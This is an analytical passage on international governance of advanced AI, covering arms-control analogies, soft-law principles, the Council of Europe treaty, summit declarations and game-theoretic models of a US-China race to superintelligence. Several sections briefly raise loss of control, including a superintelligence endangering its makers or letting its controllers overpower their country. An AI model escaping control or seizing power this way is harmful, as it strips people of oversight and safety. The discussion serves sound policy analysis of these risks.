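Because nobody can hide a nuclear explosion, the ban on biological weapons is a better guide to what happens when states can break a rule in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members agreed that using such weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" and promised not to develop, make or stockpile them, but they did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

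The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

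The Soviet government went to great trouble to hide its biological weapons programme, so it must have expected condemnation. It kept the programme going despite the norm against such weapons because it faced no penalty for a breach that nobody could prove. A government that complied had no way to prove that either. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected, said he had believed for years that the Americans were running a secret programme too.

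Governments negotiated over biological weapons inspections from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft agreement. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheating and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biological defences. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, thinks AI faces a similar obstacle because China cannot accept outside access to training processes or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

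### Principles that governments have endorsed

Most international agreements on AI are soft law, meaning non-binding commitments. Companies and campaigners help shape them, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only governments make the decisions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019. All 36 members at the time and six other countries supported them. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. The OECD revised its own principles in 2024. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) says the OECD principles have become a baseline that national strategies refer to.

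The OECD's work has also had a modest influence on law, since European legislators based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's. Many governments, including those of both critical states, have adopted the principles, but a government that ignores them risks little more than an unfavorable report.

Many more states back the ethics recommendation that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. Members are supposed to report on what they have done to implement it, but it does not bind them. The United States was outside UNESCO at the time, and Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that it had still not adopted the text after rejoining in 2023. The United States is due to leave UNESCO again at the end of 2026.

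Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold for a norm cascade, the point after which a norm spreads quickly among states, is useful only when joining shows that a government has accepted the norm. Enough states adopted UNESCO's recommendation on its first day to pass that threshold. But China was among them, and its surveillance in Xinjiang gives reason to doubt that joining showed acceptance.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

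The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China or Russia.

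By late October 2026, only the European Union had ratified the treaty, on 15 May. According to LexBlog, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so those three ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

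Signing still has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not do anything that would defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the AI convention "expressive hard law". He means that governments have used the form of a binding treaty to express support for a cause. Their reputation improves as soon as they sign, although the treaty's institutions have yet to start work.

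Some of the delay is ordinary, because ratification may require a parliamentary vote or new laws. But Portfolio also suggests a political reason. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its members will begin to interpret it and monitor how they carry it out. If governments are delaying because of this, they are hesitating at the point in the norm's life cycle where breaking it would start to have consequences for them.

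Even in force, the convention would leave governments much freedom. Article 3, reproduced on lagen.nu, requires them to apply it to public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, they need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and declare how they intend to do so. Norway has declared it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies in full, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* presents this choice as a way of combining European and American priorities.

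Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty's exemption of most private-sector activity to limit its effect. This is a serious gap for advanced AI, because private companies build most of it. The United States could ratify the treaty and still impose few new duties on OpenAI or Anthropic. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security.

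### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also held a series of AI summits, where they can agree on a text in months because nobody has to ratify it. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in warning that the most capable systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned a scientific report on AI. The warning was an early success for safety advocates, who had persuaded both critical states to describe the danger in the same words.

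Companies made the most specific promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on safety, but China did not.

In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A Chinese academic writing in Global Times (2026) cites the American refusal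 as evidence that Washington prefers a small group it can dominate. That explanation doesn't fit the British complaint, which was partly that the text did too little about governance and security.

More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had just told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". His government could still endorse the declaration because the text relied on voluntary initiatives and required very little.

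The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. The focus also shifted from catastrophic risks to sharing the benefits of AI, partly because the hosts chose the subject. But none of the declarations has gone beyond adoption, and governments face no consequences for disregarding them.

Proposals for binding rules on the most dangerous systems are still at the advocacy stage. In November 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The vote was 405 to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution does not oblige even the EU's own governments to open negotiations.

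### Why taking part might make states comply

A small group of governments has done most of this work. In September 2024, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General reviewed participation in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, took part in none. Those 118 countries may still have endorsed some principles for AI, since the count leaves out UNESCO's recommendation, but they were absent from most of the forums where governments with advanced AI industries were working out the details.

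Leaving out three fifths of the world's states may be unfair, and it may also make the rules less effective. The legal scholar Thomas Franck argued in 1990 that states feel a pull to comply with rules they regard as legitimate, and that this legitimacy comes partly from making the rules through a proper procedure. A government that joins the negotiations can also point out before it signs that it has no laboratory able to test a model, and its officials will understand what they have promised. If more countries join, companies and criminal groups have fewer places to escape the rules.

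Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1995 that states often break treaties because the wording is vague or they lack the means to comply, and less often because they decide to cheat. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* supports this view. It reports that speakers at the UN's AI meeting in Geneva said many African countries sign treaties but fail to put them into practice at home. Including these countries in negotiations will not solve this problem unless they also get money and trained staff.

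Cybercrime law gives mixed evidence on whether states refuse to join treaties they did not help draft. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to criminalise hacking and help each other investigate it. India has not joined, partly on the ground that it had no part in drafting the convention. Brazil used to make the same complaint but joined in 2022. Governments do object to being left out of the drafting, but they may join anyway if membership is useful enough.

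### The UN's panel and its first dialogue

The UN has tried to give every country a place in AI governance through two new institutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel that writes an annual report on the evidence about AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That consensus began to break down in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members.

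The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to a Russian expert with links to a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Republic. The other 72 member states did not vote.

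The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She invoked sovereignty and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Since the panel can only report on evidence, her objection makes more sense as a warning about what might follow. The United States has not always taken this position. In March 2024, under President Biden, it proposed the Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which passed without a vote.

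The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Its outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, with no binding commitments. As UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* relates, they saw views converging in four areas:

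- AI holds great promise for development, provided countries weigh the risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit from AI.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Delegations agreed less on human rights than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compares the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human-rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. *Dialogue as Governance* concludes that a human-rights approach divides governments.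 But a delegation that didn't mention human rights may not oppose that approach. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention, and some of the others may have left human rights out because they had more urgent requests.

Most of them asked for access to the technology. EJIL: Talk! identifies this as the recurring theme of the meeting and the one most likely to lead to commitments, but finds little in the statements about where governments might deal with threats to peace and security. Governments also put capacity-building first in their written submissions before the meeting, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). They were the only group to do so, and most other groups put safety first. Bringing in more governments therefore changes what the rules are about, as well as how many states might keep them. People whose main concern is catastrophe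 may find that governments in a universal forum would rather discuss data centres and training courses.

### Broad agreement and weak rules

Critics of the UN's approach object that a body which needs everyone's agreement can adopt only what its least willing member accepts. Chatham House warns that negotiations on AI could produce this kind of lowest common denominator, a criticism others had already made of the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, nearly conceded the point when she said that agreement among 193 members is "almost impossible" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The Assembly can avoid the problem by voting, as it did on the panel, but its resolutions on such matters don't bind anyone, so the United States didn't have to change anything after losing that vote by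 115.

In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a more general form of this objection, arguing that states keep most of their treaties because most treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. High compliance may then be a sign of a shallow agreement. If they are right, full compliance with the New Delhi declaration would not by itself show that the declaration had changed what states do.

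Turbov is more optimistic about what diverse governments can agree on. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies favoured similar aims but different methods. On transparency, for example, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. He proposes that governments accept each other's methods if these protect people equally well. This would make agreement easier without weakening every rule to the same level. But somebody would have to judge whether two methods are equivalent, and policy documents cannot show whether governments carry out either method.

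Defenders of participation reply that a strict rule achieves little if most states ignore it because they had no part in writing it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, is a good example. China and India at first stayed out because they thought the treaty served the rich countries. They joined in the early 1990s, after its members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Their participation led to a better bargain without weakening the treaty, and its members later tightened its limits. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so a sense of ownership was not the only reason to join.

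Broad participation matters more when more states have to act for a rule to work. A limit on training the most capable models would need the cooperation of the few states where they are developed, and the consent of 118 others would do little to enforce it today. A rule against AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks needs police and courts to enforce it in almost every country. Once the hardware to run dangerous models is cheap and widespread, rules on those models will also need enforcement almost everywhere, including by governments that had no say in them.

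States can use different institutions for the two kinds of rule. Carnegie Endowment expects a patchwork of overlapping bodies, some universal and some limited to countries with similar values or the relevant technology. It warns that this leaves gaps and lets dissatisfied governments set up rival institutions. Baerbock favours letting smaller groups go first, saying that countries can act together on protecting children before all 193 agree (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). A small group can act without the least willing state's consent, but if that state is the United States or China, the group lacks one of the two countries whose developers matter most.

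## How competition for capability works against agreement

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm from AI, and companies in both countries went on building more capable systems. Realists can explain this without assuming that either government was insincere. In their view, states that cannot rely on others for protection will put their own capability first, even when all of them would be better off agreeing to hold back.

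### From anarchy to relative gains

Kenneth Waltz gave the modern version of the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Its first premise is anarchy, which leaves states with nobody to protect them or enforce their promises. This matters more because governments can never be sure that their neighbours mean them no harm, a point John Mearsheimer stresses in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). A government can count another country's missiles but cannot see its intentions, and a peaceful leader may have an aggressive successor.

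Together these premises produce the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When a state arms for its own safety, others feel less safe and arm too, so all of them may spend more and end up no safer. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress on the border threatens nobody, but a tank division stationed to defend the border can also cross it. Defensive and offensive uses of advanced AI seem hard to tell apart, since a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can find the same weaknesses in a rival's. It is less clear whether AI will make attacking easier than defending.

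The last premise is that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could disarm or dominate the rest. A country that came second might then lose its independence. A government that believes this will judge any deal partly by what its rival gets out of it. Waltz observed that insecure states ask who will gain more, and may turn down a deal that benefits everyone.

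Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) models a state's satisfaction with a deal as V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more. Suppose the United States would gain 5 from a joint research programme and China would gain 8. If k is 0.5, US satisfaction is 3.5 and the United States accepts. If k is 2, its satisfaction is −1 and it refuses, even though it would have gained from the programme. Grieco expected k to be higher between long-standing enemies than between long-standing allies.

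Realists disagree about how much power states want. Mearsheimer thinks great powers seek as much power as they can get, because dominance is the best guarantee of survival. Defensive realists reply that a bid for dominance frightens other states into resisting it, so a sensible government seeks only enough power to be safe.

### When relative gains matter

Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern for relative gains blocks agreement mainly when there are only two or very few states. Two states that care only about their relative position have nothing to negotiate, since whatever one gains the other loses. With twenty states of similar size, a state that lets its partner gain slightly more still pulls ahead of the other eighteen. If it refuses, the others can make deals without it. Snidal's argument is less reassuring about frontier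 AI than about trade, because two countries have most of the AI capability. Japan or Brazil can share in a rival's progress with much less worry than the United States or China can.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell models states that care only about their own welfare but may have to fight later, and a rival can turn its larger gains into a stronger army. Unequal gains are dangerous, and cooperation fails, when war would do little enough damage to be tempting, but states can accept unequal gains when war would be so destructive that nobody would start one. Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China extremely destructive, so on Powell's account the two should be able to tolerate one of them benefiting more from an AI agreement. That would change if AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate.

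### A race between two states

Suppose two states can each build superintelligence and must choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one races, it gets 10 for its lead and the other loses 6. If both race, neither gains much of a lead, and each gets 2. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would reduce each state's payoff by L = 40, whoever causes it. The probability of catastrophe is q if one state races and rises to q′ if both do, because competition leaves less time for safety work. The expected payoff is therefore 10 − qL for a lone racer, −6 − qL for a state that holds back while the other races, and 2 − q′L for each state if both race.

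| | Low risk: q = 5%, q′ = 10% | High risk: q = 20%, q′ = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | Racer 8, other −8 | Racer 2, other −14 |
| Both race | −2 each | −10 each |

The low-risk case is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 8 by racing and 4 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets −2 by racing and −8 by holding back. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get −2, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. Better communication would not help, because each state would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

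In the high-risk case, a lone racer gets only 2, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to do the same. But if it expects its rival to race, it will race too, because −10 is better than −14. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 4p − 14(1 − p) and racing is worth 2p − 10(1 − p). Holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds.

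The states' incentives change when q reaches 15 per cent, where racing alone is worth exactly as much as joint restraint. If an accident raised leaders' estimate of the risk from 5 to 10 per cent, they would still race. If q were above 15 per cent and a second racer added more than 20 percentage points to the risk, each state would hold back even if its rival were racing.

Concern for relative gains can turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the high-risk case, a lone racer finishes 16 points ahead of its rival. If each government valued every point of lead as an extra quarter of a point, as Mearsheimer's power-seeking states might, racing alone would be worth 6 points and both would race. A defensive government that feared falling behind, but did not value being ahead, would still hold back if it trusted its rival. But it would need much more trust. If it counted each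 point of disadvantage as a further point lost, it would have to be about 91 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Powell would object to both calculations, because the payoffs of 10 and −6 should already include the military value of a lead.

### What a moral commitment can change

Suppose both governments now agree that racing while the other side holds back is wrong. Doing so lowers a government's payoff by m points, whether through guilt, public anger or lost allies. In the low-risk case, a lone racer gets 8 − m. If m is 3, racing alone is still worth 5, and both states race as before. The moral penalty changes this result only if it is greater than 4.

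At m = 5, racing alone is worth 3, so a state that trusts its rival will hold back. Compared with racing, holding back gains it only one point if the rival also holds back, and loses it six if the rival races. Each state therefore needs to be about 86 per cent sure that the other will hold back. Morality makes an agreement possible at this level, but a modest doubt on either side would still prevent it.

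Both governments also need to have moral scruples about racing. If only one does, the other will race regardless, and the first will race because it expects this. Each government must be able to tell that its rival has these scruples. The Soviet Union helped write the ban on biological weapons and then secretly broke it, so a government has good reason to discount a rival's claims of horror.

A moral commitment can have more effect when fear has already made restraint attractive. In the high-risk case, two states that are each 60 per cent sure the other will hold back will still race, because they need to be 67 per cent sure. A moral penalty of 1 for racing lowers that threshold to 57 per cent, so both hold back. Shared principles may also make each side more confident about what the other will do, which helps in an assurance game but makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

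A stronger commitment would treat racing as wrong even when a rival races. If any racing carried a penalty above 6, a government in the low-risk case would hold back whatever its rival did. The physicist Arthur Compton took this kind of position on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Few governments would promise their citizens to accept subjugation rather than take such a risk.

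Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. The example supports their doubt when the stakes are large. If every payoff were ten times larger, the moral penalty would have to exceed 40 to have any effect, but a bad reputation would not become ten times worse.

### Models in which losing can be as bad as disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team values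 a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and capability varies over as wide a range as safety does, the formulas give the following results. With full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero. These figures suggest another way moral agreement could help, though they are not forecasts. If people in two countries share enough values to tolerate each other's success, they have less reason to take risks to prevent it.

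Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. In the same two-team contest, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up. This is a reason not to publish who is ahead, but it doesn't apply in the same way to inspections that reveal only whether a rival is keeping a promise.

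This model assumes that a disaster can never harm a team more than winning would have benefited it. That is a strange assumption if the disaster is human extinction, and later models drop it.

### Models in which disaster can be worse

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the simplest condition for restraint. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace people at most intellectual work. In the report's model, two identical countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach it gets a payoff of A, the other gets B, and both suffer a harm c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, less than one half, of being first. Accelerating is better for each country whatever its rival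 does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Otherwise the countries face a coordination problem like the assurance game. If accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, and being first is worth 100 more than being second, each will race unless the expected harm is above 20.

Keohane's point about repeated dealings applies here too. Abraham and colleagues add a version in which the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI, and each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. The threat works well if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. The model holds the chance of arrival constant, but it would probably rise as developers got closer. Because the arrival of AGI ends the game, the threat of later punishment would then weaken just when the temptation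 to race was greatest.

Another RAND analyst, Root (2026), finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that mutual sabotage is the stable outcome in a one-time game between the United States and China, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike worsens the outlook, but accounting for cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

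Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, a rival could not safely let the United States finish. It might attack data centres first, or steal the model and keep pace. Superintelligence strong enough to defeat every army would also endanger its own makers if they lost control of it. Whoever did control it could overpower the rest of their own country, so a race meant to protect democracy might instead destroy it.

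Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states face a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game, and would prefer joint restraint. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. The other two payoffs seem to be reversed, since a state that cooperates alone gets 2 and its racing rival gets 0, which would make cooperation the better choice whatever the rival did. Swapping them produces the game that the text describes, in which a state does better by cooperating if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to cooperate. This low threshold is why they can say that verification would be enough even if it were far from perfect. The threshold depends on valuing joint restraint ten times as highly as a race, for which they offer arguments but no measurements.

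A government could see the danger of superintelligence and still race to build it. Suppose Washington thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent before holding back became the safer choice.

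### When a pause is in a state's own interest

The most detailed of these models is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), researchers at KU Leuven, two other universities and the Future of Life Institute. The paper examines when self-interest alone would lead two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for such a ban, so its assumptions deserve a close look.

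Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with none. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible, how much the winner gains over the loser (W, from 0 to 1), and the cost of losing control (C). A safe win is worth 1, so C = 5 means a catastrophe five times as bad as winning is good. There are four possible results:

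- In Preemption, both states race because they fear the rival's lead more than a catastrophe.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
- In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses but the state behind races, because the pause gives it a chance to catch up.

Under their formulas, if two evenly matched states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and technical uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), Preemption gives way to Trust when the cost C reaches about 1.6, and Trust gives way to Safe Harmony at about 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less from speed when it isn't sure that anyone can win. A smaller W also lowers them.

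A C of 1.6 is a low threshold for anyone who regards extinction as much worse than coming second. The result depends more on how risky leaders think racing is. Roussel and colleagues take their figure of 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. If a government put the risk at 5 per cent, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9.

Subversion is a problem for proposals that rely on the leading country to show restraint. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader then does best to pause, but the laggard, which would probably lose anyway, does best to race. So even if a technical lead can make it safe for the United States to pause, China may still do better by racing.

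When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still wins, without any risk, so the model compares reckless development with perfectly safe development. Under the moratorium that campaigners want, nobody would get the benefits of superintelligence until scientists knew how to build it safely. That might take decades, and governments would find it harder to accept. The summary in *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says a moratorium can be in a state's interest under identifiable conditions, and treats whether those conditions now hold as a separate question.

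### Three dangers of trying to win

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. A country that starts a race may lose it, provoke a war, or build an AI that nobody controls. Arms races have always carried the first two risks. The third is new, and a country could bring it about by winning the race.

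Competition for AI capability could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which may tempt some governments to automate decisions about nuclear launches. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rival governments may each believe they would win. A government may also attack because it fears its rival is about to gain a permanent lead.

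Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to make AI safe, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of its AI. For the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. States can cooperate in this way even if neither trusts the other to stop racing. In the worked example, however, research that cut the risks from the high case to the low case would make racing more attractive and turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Two racing states would still be better off, at −2 each instead of −10, but they would lose the chance of agreeing to hold back.

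### Would being first be decisive?

The case for racing depends heavily on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say this would require a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by stopping every missile.

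According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. However, that gap was between ordinary commercial models, and governments could learn little from it about a system that could rapidly improve itself.

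If Fearon is right, Powell's theory suggests that the two countries can safely let each other gain. Rendall and colleagues reply that speculating about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that even a false belief in a decisive advantage would be dangerous, because a government that feared a first strike might attack early in a crisis.

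The same uncertainty weakens the prediction that a rival would attack to stop an AI project. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They consider an attack more likely if the project's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. After all, the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

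### Who decides, and how much danger they see

All these models treat a state as one rational person, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real policy results from many smaller contests within each country. An American president faces an election every four years and may value a success before the vote more than safety after it. Elections also affect whether other states trust American commitments. In the high-risk example, Beijing would hold back only if it were at least two-thirds sure of American restraint. It would race if it gave the next president only a 60 per cent chance of keeping the deal, even if it trusted the current one completely.

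Officials can also misjudge whether a rival is ahead, or whether it is racing at all. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and Air Force officers believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Some people now doubt that China is racing to superintelligence.

Governments act on the danger they perceive, so perceived danger may matter more than any other variable in the models. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern has been growing, citing a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, and the Bletchley summit a month later. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, even though public concern persisted.

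The AI incidents of summer 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, were a better test. By September the heads of leading American companies were supporting a slower pace, which would cost them money. President Trump still dismissed the alarm. Rendall and colleagues say his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers want. We can infer little about his view from the planned talks with China, because a government that still plans to race loses little by talking. These public statements and decisions don't show what probability of disaster either president has in mind, but they suggest that perceived risk rose more among the people who build AI than in the White House.

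Chinese opinion is also divided, between official worry about losing control of AI and suspicion of American motives. Alarm in only one government would not prevent a race. If Washington accepted the high estimates of risk while Beijing still accepted the low ones, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington would then race too, despite its higher estimate of the risk.

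## How a technical lead is meant to produce good rules

If rivals can't trust each other to hold back, one country might try to get so far ahead that it doesn't have to rely on trust. Many American officials and AI executives favour this approach, arguing that a large technical lead would let the United States and its allies write the rules for advanced AI.

Supporters of technical leadership argue that the leading country has bargaining power because it can grant or refuse access to things that others need, at present mainly advanced chips and the most capable models. It can use that power to spread its standards, for example by selling chips only to data centres that follow its security rules. They also argue that if its rivals are far behind, it can spend months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead afterwards.

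Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contains one of the fullest versions of this argument. In its hopeful scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules. The lead also attracts allies, whose business and support increase it. In the other scenario, Chinese laboratories are only months behind, so companies feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate them.

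The argument can fail at any step. Control of chips gives no power over a country that can get them elsewhere. A government may use its bargaining power to win export orders and neglect safety. It may also have time to be careful but choose to go faster.

### Does international order need a leader?

Hegemonic stability theory holds that a dominant state makes international order possible. The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the theory its most hopeful form in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country would stabilise the world economy by keeping its market open, lending when others stopped, and supplying cash in a panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling. In his account, leadership is a costly service that benefits everyone.

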